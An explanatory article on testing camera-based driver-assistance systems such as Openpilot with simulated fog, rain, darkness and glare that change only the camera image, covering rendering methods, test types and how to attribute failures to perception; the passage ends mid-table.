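# Weather and lighting tests that change only what a driving system's cameras see

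## How a camera-based driving system works and what weather changes in it

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake to hold their lane and keep their distance from the car in front, while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, classes such systems as level 2 on its scale of driving automation. Some combine cameras with radar, and others work mainly or wholly from camera images. Cameras are cheap and can pick out painted lines, which radar cannot, but they depend on light. Rain, fog, darkness and a low sun all change the picture that reaches the software.

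Testing a car in real bad weather is slow, and the results are hard to interpret. If the car brakes late in a storm, the cause may be a poor image or a slick road, and a record of the drive may not show which. One family of tests removes this ambiguity by changing the weather only in the camera image, so the car still handles as it would on a dry road.

### From one frame to the next

Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, is a convenient example because researchers can log what happens between receiving a camera image and braking. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) ran a modified copy at the University of Tennessee and described its stages in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*.

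A camera behind the windscreen supplies a sequence of recent images to a neural network called Supercombo. Its two outputs that matter for control are a path for the car to follow over the next moments and an estimate of the distance to the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead. Control software turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. It includes a model predictive controller, which plans the best series of commands for a short period ahead, applies the first part and then recalculates. It also includes a PID controller, which makes corrections based on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The car moves, the camera takes its next image from a slightly different place, and the cycle repeats. Beck and colleagues logged their runs 20 times a second. At 30 mph, a car travels about 67 centimetres between samples.

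Perception is the part of this chain that turns images into lanes, obstacles and distances, and it does at least three jobs.

Lane detection locates the lane lines, or the path of the lane, in the image. It can miss a line, for instance when glare washes out worn paint. It can also report a line that doesn't exist, for instance when a wet tar seam shines much like paint. Or it can find the right line but place it half a metre too far left, which is harder to notice in a log because no line seems to be missing.

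Path prediction estimates where the car will or should be a moment from now. Openpilot's network predicts a series of future positions for every image, and Beck and colleagues concentrated on the position 500 milliseconds ahead, which is about 6.7 metres down the road at 30 mph. The network produces a path even when the lane lines aren't visible, so a failure is usually a misplaced path, such as one that drifts towards the verge or straightens out a bend. The effect of a line missed by lane detection often becomes apparent only at this stage. Beck and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the predicted position and the middle of the lane.

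Obstacle detection reports whether something is in the way and how far off it is. If the system misses a vehicle, the car doesn't brake, and if it detects one that isn't there, the car brakes hard on an empty road. When it detects a real vehicle but gets the distance wrong, the direction of the error matters a great deal. Suppose the lead vehicle is 40 metres away and the system estimates 50. The detection ratio, estimated distance divided by true distance, is 1.25, and a controller that should start braking at 50 metres will start at 40. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake early, which annoys the passengers and may surprise the driver behind but leaves more room in front.

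According to Beck and colleagues, Openpilot calculates distance by combining estimates of distance, relative speed and absolute speed, rather than using a single network output. An error in relative speed can therefore also affect the distance used for braking. In normal use, the car's built-in radar contributes as well. Beck and colleagues switched off the radar and all sensor-based localization, which left the camera images as the system's only view of the road. This helps isolate the effect of weather on the cameras, since radar can't correct for a bad image. But their results therefore describe a camera-only variant of Openpilot, and a car with working radar might do better in the same fog.

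### What weather does to a drive

On a real road, weather and lighting change the camera image. Fog reduces contrast, drops on the windscreen blur and bend the scene, a low sun saturates part of the sensor, and darkness limits the visible scene to what headlights and street lamps reach. Wet or icy surfaces also reduce grip by lowering the friction coefficient (the ratio of the largest tyre force to the load on the tyre). Other drivers slow down, leave longer gaps or brake for spray, so the lead vehicle moves differently in a real storm than on a sunny afternoon.

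A perception-only perturbation is a change of weather or light that alters the camera image but not how the vehicle moves. Two equations state this precisely. Let *x* be the state of the vehicle (position, heading, speed), *w* the weather and light, *y* the camera image and *u* the commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Then:

y = h(x, w)

x(next) = f(x, u)

The function *h* covers everything between the scene and the finished image: light, air, lens and sensor. The function *f* describes how the vehicle responds to its commands, including the effect of tyre grip. Weather appears in *h* but not in *f*. Modelling a real car on a wet road would require f(x, u, w) instead. The tester also has to make the surrounding traffic behave the same way in all weather, so that changes in other drivers' behaviour don't affect the results. Beck and colleagues did this by using a lead vehicle that either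 stood still or drove at a steady 30 mph.

Since the system computes the command *u* from the images, weather can affect the car's motion only by changing the images, and through them the commands. If two runs have the same software and starting state but different weather, any difference in the car's behavior must have come through the camera, provided the runs are repeatable. Computing delays and small timing differences can make even runs in identical weather differ slightly, so a careful tester compares groups of runs rather than single ones.

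The argument applies to a run as a whole, but it is weaker for any one instant within the run. Once the car in fog receives a command that differs from the one given in clear air, the two cars are in different places, and from then on their images differ because of both the fog and the cars' positions. Beck and colleagues describe the effect of the earlier trajectory on later images as causal and cascading. If the distance estimate is 20 per cent too high eight seconds into a run, fog may have spoiled that image, or an earlier steering error may have brought the car to an awkward angle.

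The study also supplies a concrete *f*. To move the virtual car, Beck and colleagues used a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel and calculates motion from geometry. The position advances by speed times time in the direction of the heading, and the heading changes according to

θ(next) = θ + (v · tan δ · cos β / L) · Δt

where θ is the heading, *v* the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels, *L* the distance between the axles (2.69 metres for the Toyota RAV4 in the study) and Δt a time step of 10 milliseconds. The remaining term, β, is the small angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre travels; in a kinematic model it follows from the steering geometry and has nothing to do with skidding. A steering wheel turned by 14.3 degrees turns the RAV4's front wheels by one degree, and at 30 mph the formula then gives a change of heading of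 about five degrees per second. It gives the same five degrees in sunshine, in a downpour and on ice. A real car on ice would turn less than that, and the equation has no term in which to enter the loss.

Some real conditions come close to changing only what the cameras see. Darkness and low sun do not affect tyre grip, and neither does fog if the road stays dry, though fog often leaves it damp. Human drivers also see worse in all three conditions and adjust how they drive, so even these fit the definition only approximately. Rain, snow and ice do not fit it because they change grip as well as the image. Black ice greatly reduces grip but hardly changes the image. A perception-only test therefore reproduces most of what night does to a car, but only part of what rain does.

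### CARLA's weather

Much research of this kind uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Testers can change its weather while the simulation runs by setting numbers for conditions such as cloudiness, rain, fog, wind and the angle of the sun, or by choosing a preset such as WetCloudySunset. According to the official documentation page *1st. World and client*, "Changes in the weather do not affect physics"; they only change what the camera sensors capture. Every weather change in CARLA is therefore a perception-only perturbation unless the tester adds something to it, so a road can look flooded while tires grip it as if it were dry.

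The simulated weather also leaves other sensors at least partly unaffected. The documentation of Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenarios, repeats CARLA's descriptions of the weather settings: clouds, rain and puddles affect only the colour camera, and wind moves the clouds, raindrops and plants without pushing the car. A system that combines a camera with laser scanning would therefore receive a rainy picture and a dry-weather scan of the same street, so it could look more robust in simulated rain than it would be in real rain.

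Street lights in CARLA come on automatically when the sun drops below the horizon, but the tester has to turn on vehicle lights, and some vehicle models had none when the developers wrote the documentation. A script that only lowers the sun would test a car driving without headlights behind another car without tail lights. Beck and colleagues turned on both vehicles' headlights in their night runs.

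CARLA can simulate slippery roads, but it does so separately from its weather settings. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* explains how to place an invisible box on the map that changes the friction of wheels inside it; the example sets friction to zero. CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* describes a friction setting for each wheel. Because the simulator does not link friction to rain, a tester can create a sunny street with no grip or a flooded one with perfect grip. To imitate real rain, the tester has to choose a rain setting and a friction value separately and justify the pairing.

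The documentation page with the note on physics is for version 0.9.9, from April 2020, and CARLA has changed considerably since. In version 0.10.0, the CARLA team moved the simulator to a newer game engine with much more realistic camera images (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). The most recent release listed as of April 2026 is 0.9.16, which still uses the older engine. It added a link to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's output, including its weather and lighting, from a text prompt (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). Because the model only alters finished output, it doesn't affect the tyres, so it is another way to change *h* without changing *f*.

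For the newer engine, the code in CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, which carries a 2026 copyright line, sends wetness and wind to the materials that determine how surfaces and plants look. Wetness in this code is therefore a matter of shading. According to a comment in the file, an earlier step had scaled a wetness setting of 90 down to roughly 0.009 by the time it reached the road surface, and the road did not look wet at all. A tester who relies on the number without looking at the picture may be testing a dry-looking road. The functions in CARLA's *AWeather Class Reference* deal with sky, rain, lens effects, street lights and recording, and none of them concerns vehicles or tyres. On CARLA's reference page for the weather settings, the functions that use rain, puddles and wetness likewise belong to weather, sky, presets and replay.

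This makes it very likely that the separation still holds but doesn't prove it, because some of the weather handling runs in visual scripts outside the listed code, and source code can differ from a packaged release. Anyone who relies on the separation can check it in a few minutes by braking the same virtual car from the same speed under a clear sky and in the heaviest rain, with fixed commands and no perception software, and comparing the stopping distances.

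### Kinds of test

An open-loop test records the system's outputs without using them to control the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer and brake the vehicle, which changes the images that the system receives next. An open-loop test can show that a distance estimate was wrong by ten metres, but a closed-loop test is needed to find out whether the car then hits anything, because later images may lead the system to correct the mistake in time or make it worse.

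Fixed-trajectory replay is an open-loop test in which a virtual vehicle follows a recorded path while the perception software processes the rendered images. The vehicle is in the same place at the same moment in every weather, so earlier errors do not affect later images. Beck and colleagues call this model-in-the-loop, a term that usually means something different elsewhere in the car industry. The test needs no physical car and can run faster than real time.

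Software-in-the-loop is a closed-loop test in which the simulator's physics model replaces the vehicle. The driving system sends its commands to CARLA, which calculates how a car of a given weight and wheelbase would respond.

Vehicle-in-the-loop is a closed-loop test in which a real vehicle on rollers responds to a simulated scene. At the University of Tennessee, Openpilot sent commands to the RAV4 over the car's internal data network. Beck and colleagues fed the car's measured wheel speeds and steering angle into the bicycle model above to move the virtual car and produce the next image. This kind of test doesn't use CARLA's physics model. The steering, the brakes and their delays are those of a real car, and the rollers under its tyres stay the same whatever weather CARLA renders.

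## How rain, fog, darkness and glare are put into the camera image

A perception-only test has to change *h*, the process that turns a scene into a camera image, the way real weather does. Fog affects light on its way from an object to the lens, a raindrop on the windscreen affects it just in front of the camera, and glare depends largely on how the camera sets its exposure. Because these effects arise differently, a method that imitates one accurately can still get the others wrong.

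Annex E of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sorts such effects by mechanism. For cameras, it covers objects or dirt that block the view, particles in the air that blur the scene and lower its contrast, and light too bright for the sensor to record. For each mechanism, it lists quantities that a tester can vary, such as visibility in metres, and driving situations to try them in, such as a car cutting in ahead.

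### Fog

Most fog simulation starts from one equation:

I = J · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd))

Here *I* is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image, and *J* is its brightness in clear air. *A* is the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing behind it is visible. The distance from the camera to the object is *d*, in metres, and β is the scattering coefficient, in units of m⁻¹, which is higher in denser fog. The factor exp(−βd) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The second term is the daylight that the fog droplets scatter towards the camera.

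Subtracting *A* from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) · exp(−βd). The difference between an object and the fog behind it therefore shrinks by the same factor whether the object is dark or bright. The meteorological optical range, the usual measure of visibility, is the distance *V* at which that factor falls to 5 per cent. This gives V = −ln(0.05)/β, the formula in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025), or about 3/β.

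With β = 0.06 per metre, visibility is about 50 metres. A car keeps about 30 per cent of its contrast at 20 metres and 9 per cent at 40. If its paintwork has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the fog has a brightness of 200, the car's pixels rise to about 152 at 20 metres and about 185 at 40.

The 5 per cent threshold is a convention. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also gives a formula for a 2 per cent threshold, V = 3.912/β, under which fog with a visibility of 50 metres at the 5 per cent threshold has a visibility of 65 metres. If a test report gives only "visibility 50 metres" without the threshold, the density of the fog is uncertain by almost a third.

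The equation is simple because it assumes that β is the same everywhere and for every colour. In *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*, von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann calculated separate coefficients for red, green and blue from the size and concentration of the droplets. Annex E distinguishes fog that fills the whole view from patches around a vehicle and from banks or spray along the lane. A single β can represent only the first case. Spray behind a lorry, for example, hides the lorry much more than the verge.

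Fog is even harder to simulate at night, because the light comes from lamps. Light from a car's own headlights crosses the fog twice, out and back. If another car is 40 metres ahead in the fog above, the light travels 80 metres and less than 1 per cent of it survives. The droplets also scatter some of the beam straight back into the camera. Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, add a separate term for this scattered light and measure it, because it is difficult to derive from theory. They pointed a camera through a fog chamber at a black-and-white target and moved a lamp around the target from 0 to 85 degrees. The lamp's angle substantially changed the target's visibility. The optical range does not include this angle, so two night scenes with the same optical range can look quite different to a driving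 system.

Tail lamps add another complication because they may be the main sign of a vehicle at night, and in fog each one has a bright veil around it that fades outwards. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, rendered foggy scenes both under natural sky light and with street lamps and vehicle lights. They used visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, so even their thickest fog had three times the visibility of the 50-metre example.

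### Rain

Falling drops, drops on the glass and a wet road affect the image differently, and a program that draws only falling drops will miss much of what makes rain difficult.

A falling raindrop appears as a streak because it moves during the exposure. In 16.7 milliseconds, a large drop falling at 9 metres per second travels about 15 centimetres, while a car at 30 mph moves forward about 22 centimetres. Streaks near the lens are long and faint, and distant drops merge into a haze that engineers can model with the fog equation.

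Von Bernuth and colleagues built the same effect for snow. They filled a virtual box in front of the camera with flakes whose number and size depended on the snowfall rate. Wind, gravity and the car's speed determined how each flake moved. To imitate motion blur, they divided each exposure into about 30 steps, drew the flakes at every step and averaged the results. For rain, CARLA combines a separate particle effect in front of each camera with an effect over the whole image.

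A drop on the lens or windscreen acts as a small lens, so the patch of road behind it looks bent and blurred. The drop also stays in place while the scene moves, so it can hide the same part of the image for seconds, until a wiper or the wind removes it, whereas a streak may hide part of a lane line for one frame. The Japanese framework classifies these drops under refraction, separately from rain in the air. It treats the two as mutually exclusive to keep its tests systematic, though in a real shower they usually occur together.

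Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions. A film of water makes it smoother, and at the shallow angle from which a forward camera views the road, the wet surface can act almost like a mirror. Some parts of the road look darker and others very bright, and a tail lamp's reflection may appear beneath it. Cao and Ramezani (2022), in *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles*, warn that light from puddles can confuse object recognition and strengthen lens flare. These reflections depend on the position of every lamp and vehicle, so pasting streaks onto an image of a dry street doesn't reproduce them convincingly.

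### Darkness

In Annex E, a pixel's value is the brightness of the scene multiplied by the exposure time, the gain (electronic amplification) and several camera constants. When the scene gets darker, the camera has to increase the exposure time or the gain to keep the picture usable, and both have drawbacks.

A longer exposure blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. At 30 mph a car travels about 7 centimetres in 5 milliseconds and 40 centimetres in 30. Higher gain amplifies noise along with the picture. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by roughly its square root, which is about 1 per cent for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for one that collects 100. Darkening a daytime photograph does not add this blur or noise, so the result is sharper and less noisy than a real photograph taken at night.

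Darkening a daytime image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor also gets the lighting wrong, because it dims the lamps and keeps the shadows cast by the sun. At night, street lamps and tail lights stay bright while their surroundings go dark. Headlights illuminate a limited area, and their light falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian at 40 metres receives a quarter of the light that reaches one at 20.

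### Low sun

Every camera sensor has a maximum brightness it can record. Where the light is brighter than that, all the pixels turn the same white and the detail is lost, which engineers call saturation. Software can't recover a lane line from a saturated area because the image doesn't contain one.

A camera adjusts its exposure to prevent washed-out images, but the correction comes a frame late. According to the Japanese framework, exposure control measures the average brightness of part of one frame and corrects the exposure of the next. A car coming out of a tunnel into low sun will therefore record at least one washed-out frame. If the sun is in view, some areas may remain white even after the correction, while the shorter exposure makes the shaded road darker. A test that adds a white disc to an otherwise normal photograph leaves out this darkening.

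Flare is light that scatters or bounces between the surfaces of the lens and windscreen. It can lower contrast far from the sun's position in the image, and it moves when the car turns. Low sun also casts long shadows. On flat ground, a shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation, so a car 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow of about 17 metres when the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon. The shadow's edge may run along the lane like a painted line, or the shadow may cover a real line and reduce its contrast.

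In CARLA the sun's height and compass direction are separate settings, and the default height is 75 degrees, so to produce glare the tester has to lower the sun and move it in front of the camera. The amount of glare also depends on the virtual camera. CARLA's weather code has separate controls for exposure compensation and the upper limit of automatic exposure. If a tester changes these between runs, the sun is no longer the only difference between them.

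### Four ways of making the images

Testers can apply a filter to recorded images, change the weather in a simulator, add weather effects calculated from physics to a recording, or have a generative model redraw a drive in other weather. The methods differ mainly in how much information they use about the scene shown in the image.

| Method | Depth | Consecutive frames | Scene lighting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
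| Filter on recorded images | Usually ignored | May flicker if the program treats each frame separately | Mostly unchanged | A few milliseconds per image for simple effects |
| Simulator settings | Exact for the virtual scene | Consistent | Recalculated, within the limits of the graphics engine | A graphics processor and the work of building the scene |
| Physics-based weather on recordings | As good as the depth map | Consistent if depth and particle paths are | Mostly that of the original day | Heavy calculation, plus depth measurements |
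| Generative re-rendering | Learned or supplied as a guide | Learned, and not guaranteed | Plausible rather than calculated | A large model and repeated passes over the video |

Filters make it easy to test many recordings. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) used them in *RoboDriveVLM* to test path prediction on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They blended layers of noise or other degradation into the images and adjusted brightness and contrast to imitate fog, snow and rain. They also made dark, bright and motion-blurred versions, with three strengths of each. They applied every type of disturbance to the same 250 driving scenes and 5,689 frames, so the scenery could not explain a difference in results between fog and snow. But a filter that whitens the whole image equally will hide a nearby car more than real fog would, and a distant car less.

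Calculating the distance to every pixel corrects this if the distances are accurate. Von Bernuth and colleagues calculated them from stereo images and found that tiny errors in the depth map left obvious bright or dark spots in the fog. They made 69 versions of a set of 468 street images, with different amounts of snow and fog. An object detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 70.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent as the weather grew worse. Some of that fall may come from the spots, which real fog doesn't have.

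A simulator avoids the problem because it has the exact position of everything in its world. But that world is artificial, so asphalt, paint and foliage may look wrong even on a clear day. A simulator also lets the car take a different path from one run to the next, which a recorded drive can't do. Filters can be used in closed-loop tests too, but only if they can process live images from a simulator or a real camera fast enough.

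Generative models are meant to change the weather in a recording more thoroughly than a filter can while keeping its realism. *AutoAWG* (2026) describes a video diffusion model, a network that produces video by removing noise in steps. The model receives a structural sketch of the original scene and fills in colours and textures for night, rain, snow or fog, so the labels on cars and lanes should remain valid. In training, it receives either no finished frames or only the first one and has to produce the rest, which teaches it to keep a scene steady over time. According to the paper, earlier methods often made night scenes too bright.

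Checking a redrawn image is difficult because nobody can record the same traffic, in the same positions, in both sunshine and fog. The image may look convincing and still have a lane line 20 centimetres out of place. This is a serious fault in a perception-only test, since the system may then fail because of the misplaced line rather than the weather. A tester can at least compare the positions of lines and vehicles with the labels of the original recording.

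*RealWeather* (2026), which uses a model that generates driving video, reports that its speed is limited by the model's size and the number of sampling steps, and that users can't choose exactly where a puddle forms or which surfaces the snow covers. Other recent work uses more explicit geometry. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) edits driving videos through G-buffers, which store properties such as depth and surface direction for each pixel. CARLA's link to Cosmos Transfer1 re-renders a simulated scene with a generative model.

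### One number for each condition

*Worsening Perception* (Fursa, Fandi and colleagues, 2021) used a driverless racing car that finds its way between coloured cones. The car's mapping and steering software receives only a list of cones and their positions, never the camera image. Fursa and colleagues therefore argued that simulated weather is good enough for testing this software if it makes the cone detector fail as often as real weather would, even if it doesn't look real.

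They used two effects, each controlled by a single value from 0 to 1. One scattered translucent circles over the image to imitate drops on the lens, and the other darkened the whole image. On a laptop processor, the circles took 8 milliseconds per image and the darkening took 3, fast enough to run while the car was driving.

To set the controls, the team collected 3,058 real images on test tracks and labelled nearly 24,000 cones by hand. They sprayed water on the lens for some recordings and made others at dusk. They measured the detector's mean average precision, which averages the precision score over the types of cone. It was 0.793 in good conditions, 0.587 with heavy drops, 0.273 at sunset and 0.010 at night. They then adjusted each control until the artificial images gave a similar score. For example, a darkening of 0.78 lowered the score on images from their simulator from 0.715 to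 0.273, the same as at the real sunset.

This is a sensible way to test steering software, but two sets of images can have the same average score even when the detector misses different cones in each. Missing the same cone for two seconds may send the car off the track, which is much worse than missing a random cone in each frame. The method also can't show how well a new detector copes with dusk, because the tester chose the darkness to match the old detector's failures. A detector trained on more night images would need a new setting.

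Fursa and colleagues also found that objects had sharper edges in their simulated darkness than in the real recordings, and suggested modelling blur and the camera's automatic sensitivity. They briefly tried adding artificial sun flare and random shadows. The flare looked realistic, but a simple filter could not put shadows in the right places, and they thought a simulator might do this better.

### Why severity levels are hard to compare

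Corruption benchmarks, which apply fixed types of disturbance to a standard set of images, usually number the strength of each disturbance from 1 to 5. The same level is not necessarily equally strong for different types of disturbance. If a system copes with level 3 blur but fails in level 3 fog, the fog may simply have been a stronger disturbance, so the result doesn't show that the system is more sensitive to fog.

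In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much such severity levels change an image. They applied the corruption functions of ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, to everyday photographs. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two images pixel by pixel and is lower when they differ more. It was 13.9 decibels for the weakest fog and 20.8 for the strongest Gaussian blur. These figures correspond to typical pixel differences of about 51 and 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the weakest fog changed the pixels about twice as much as the strongest blur.

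LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, reversed the order. It gave 0.206 for the weakest fog and 0.544 for the strongest blur, with higher values meaning larger differences. This makes sense because fog shifts the brightness of large areas but leaves many outlines intact, while blur destroys fine detail without changing the average brightness much. Neither number measures how hard the image is for a driving system, and Becker and colleagues warn against using them that way.

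Even within one type of weather, the steps between levels can be uneven. Snow at levels 2 and 3 had almost the same signal-to-noise ratio, and frost at level 3 changed the pixels more than frost at level 4. A sudden bend in a graph of failures against level may therefore come from the scale rather than the driving system.

Becker and colleagues propose describing each disturbance by its cause as well as its appearance. They distinguish four causes: the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing or rendering of the image, and faults in transfer or the wider system. Combining these with visual effects such as noise, blur and lighting changes gives 12 groups. The cause matters because an image can blur when the lens is out of focus, when the car moves during the exposure or when software smooths away noise. A detector that copes with a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail with motion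 blur on a dark road.

Simulators have a similar problem with percentages. CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* limits settings such as cloudiness to between 0 and 100, with no physical unit. Fog has a density setting and separate settings for distance and falloff, so "60% fog" doesn't mean 60 metres of visibility or a 60 per cent loss of light. Scores that estimate how foggy a photograph looks don't solve this either. Ding (2024) notes in *Estimating Fog Parameters From an Image Sequence Using Non Linear Optimisation* that such scores may agree well with human judgement, but that their developers have not shown how to convert them into β.

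A tester can instead measure β in the simulator by placing a dark object at several known distances and comparing its contrast against the background in fog and in clear air. If 30 per cent of the clear-air contrast remains at 20 metres, β is −ln(0.30)/20, or about 0.06 per metre, and visibility is about 50 metres. About 9 per cent should then remain at 40 metres. If 20 per cent remains, the simulated fog does not follow the standard equation with a constant density. The measurement needs a fixed exposure and pixel values proportional to light, because automatic exposure and the contrast adjustments in ordinary images would distort the result.

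## The case for changing only what the camera sees

A simulated storm in which the tyres grip as if the road were dry is less realistic than a real one, but its results are easier to interpret because the weather can affect the drive only through the camera images. If a car stops safely in clear air but crashes in fog, and only the images have changed, the failure must have started in perception.

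### One route to the crash or two

In a perception-only test, fog changes only the camera image. The perception software might then place the lead vehicle farther away than it is, so the controller brakes late. The car responds to the brake command as it would on a dry road and hits the vehicle in front.

When only the camera images change, any effect on driving has to start with perception. As long as perception gives the same outputs in fog as in clear air, the controller sends the same commands and the car follows the same path. The first difference in motion therefore follows a difference in perception's outputs, however long the run lasts. Beck and colleagues reason this way about their Openpilot runs. Because they changed only the images, they attribute the differences in braking to the images.

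Weather that also reduces grip can affect the car in a way that doesn't involve the camera. On ice or water, the same brake command slows the car less, so it takes longer to stop and travels further. For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 mph in freezing rain and starts to brake when it estimates the gap at 50 metres. It would need 30 metres to stop on a dry road, braking at 3 m/s², but 45 metres on ice that allows only 2 m/s².

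Suppose a car is set to brake when the gap ahead is 50 metres. If rain affects only the image and the system overestimates the gap by a quarter, the car starts braking at 40 metres and stops with 10 to spare. If rain affects only the road, the car starts braking at 50 metres and stops with 5 to spare. With both effects, it needs 45 metres to stop but has only 40, so it crashes. A tester who ran only the combined version could blame just the camera or just the tyres, when both contributed. Changing the image alone shows how much of the problem comes from perception, although this car would have passed that test.

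According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), public driving data consist mainly of images and trajectories and often lack information on what caused a perception error or a handling problem.

The argument proves that perception changed, but not that it made an error. Suppose a system always underestimates distance in clear air, and its engineers have tuned the controller to compensate. If fog happens to make the estimate correct, the car will brake later than it did in clear air and may crash, even though the estimate is more accurate. To establish an error, the tester has to compare the estimate in fog with the true distance, which a simulator supplies, as well as with the estimate in clear air.

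### Four runs in clear air and fog

In a closed loop, each change in the car's path also changes its later images. Fixed-trajectory replay removes this feedback.

An invented example shows what driving and replay each contribute. The car again approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 mph and starts to brake at an estimated 50 metres. This time the controller never brakes harder than 2 m/s², so the car needs 45 metres to stop even on a dry road. Both replays use the path from the clear drive.

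| Run | Estimate at a true distance of 45 m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, driven | 45 m | Brakes at 50 m and stops 5 m short |
| Fog, driven | 56 m | Brakes at 40 m and hits the vehicle at about 10 mph |
| Clear, replayed | 45 m | None, because the path is fixed |
| Fog, replayed | 52 m | None, because the path is fixed |

Comparing the two drives shows the fog's total effect, an estimate 11 metres too long and a collision. Comparing the two replays shows how much of this comes directly from the foggy image. The car's position and speed are the same in both replays, so the fog accounts for the whole 7-metre difference.

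The remaining 4 metres come from feedback. In the clear drive, the car has already been slowing for 5 metres when it is 45 metres from the vehicle. In the foggy drive, the car is still at full speed at that point and may have drifted sideways, so its software receives a different sequence of images.

The replay also gives a rough idea of whether the fog's direct effect was enough to cause the crash. An estimate of 52 metres at a true distance of 45 is about 16 per cent too long. If the error stayed at 16 per cent throughout the approach, braking would start at about 43 metres and the car would hit the vehicle at about 6 mph. In this example, feedback made the crash worse but wasn't necessary for it.

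The clear replay checks the equipment. The software receives the same scenes as in the clear drive, so its estimates should match. If they don't, timing or some leftover state in the software is affecting the results, and the tester can't confidently attribute the other differences to fog.

The foggy runs allow a similar check. The foggy drive follows the same path as the foggy replay until the cars' paths separate, so in a perfectly repeatable simulator the replay must contain the change that made them separate. If perception behaves identically in both replays and the car still crashes in the foggy drive, something is wrong with the test.

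The split into 7 and 4 metres depends on which path the tester replays. On the path of the foggy drive, the image might account for 8 metres and feedback for 3, because fog may do more harm at a higher speed or from a worse angle. Beck and colleagues recorded paths at night behind a black sedan and replayed them for every weather condition and for a different lead vehicle. They describe the choice as arbitrary. Such a path is good enough for comparing kinds of weather, but the sizes of the errors apply only to that path.

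### The controller and the network

A controller can hide a perception error. In the example above, the car limited to 2 m/s² crashes after it starts braking at 40 metres. If it could brake at 3 m/s², it would stop with 10 metres to spare after the same error. A tester who counted only crashes would then find no problem, although the car's distance estimate was still wrong by a quarter.

A controller can also magnify an error. If the software places a vehicle at 15 metres instead of 40 in a single image, the average error for the run hardly changes, but a controller that reacts at once will brake hard for no reason. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports driving failures caused by perception errors that looked harmless on common measures. *How Do We Fail?* (2022), on laser scanners in bad weather, similarly warns that small detection errors may grow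 when later software uses the detections to predict where other vehicles will go.

Some failures may depend on how perception and planning work together. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested Openpilot as a whole in a closed loop in CARLA and estimated about one failure per 1,250 miles of highway driving. They argue that testing the parts separately and combining the results does not give the true risk of the whole system, and that inserting test equipment between the parts can change the failures. In a perception-only test, a changed image may cause a crash that depends on both perception and planning, and changing the planner could be the easiest way to prevent it.

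The test also does not show why the network reacted to the weather as it did. Beck and colleagues could not explain why Openpilot's network led to safer stops in sun glare than in ordinary midday light, and they doubted that anyone could without access to the network's design. An overestimate in fog could come, for example, from the vehicle's faded outline, the glow around its tail lamps or a shortage of foggy images in training.

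More images can narrow down the possible causes. A tester might restore the vehicle's normal contrast and leave the rest of the scene foggy. If the distance estimate recovers, the faded outline probably caused the error. This would show which part of the image affects the network's estimate, but not how the network calculates distance from it.

### Repetition, safety and cost

The causal argument is strongest when a tester can repeat a run exactly. Openpilot normally runs in real time, and its parts run without synchronizing with one another, so small timing differences can alter a drive. Norden and colleagues built a version that is synchronized with the simulator's clock and behaves the same way every time. With such software, a tester can rerun a crash and change only the position of the sun. Runs with a real car on rollers are harder to repeat exactly, because the brakes warm up and the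 mechanical parts respond slightly differently each time.

A simulated collision injures nobody, so the tester can thicken the fog step by step until the system fails. Tests with real vehicles need more caution, even indoors. Beck and colleagues, for example, kept test speeds below 40 mph to protect the equipment.

Some facilities produce artificial rain and fog around a real car, but Fursa and colleagues point out that these facilities are expensive, need careful scheduling and are not open to everyone. Driving on public roads until enough bad weather occurs takes even longer. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites estimates that a system would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate its safety with 95 per cent confidence, and its makers would have to repeat the driving after modifying it. Beck and colleagues used replay for 333 runs with different sun positions,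 which would have been slow and costly with the car on rollers.

Most of these advantages come from simulation itself, so a simulator that also changed grip would share them. Leaving grip unchanged also lets testers vary one factor at a time. Replay can't test grip anyway, because a car on a fixed path can't skid.

Testers can still mix factors by accident. Beck and colleagues' rain condition combined CARLA's heaviest rain with a little fog in mid-afternoon, while one of their clear conditions was set in the evening. These two conditions differ in rain, fog and the height of the sun. All three act through the image, so comparing the conditions still tests perception, but it doesn't show which factor mattered.

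### The same division in safety engineering

Japanese car manufacturers use a similar division to plan safety tests for automated vehicles. Their framework, now in version 4.0 (March 2026), covers systems at level 3 and above, which do all the driving while they are active. It divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and assigns a class of disturbance to each.

| Process | What it produces | Disturbance | Example |
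|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Positions of the car and surrounding traffic | Perception disturbance | Low sun shining into the camera |
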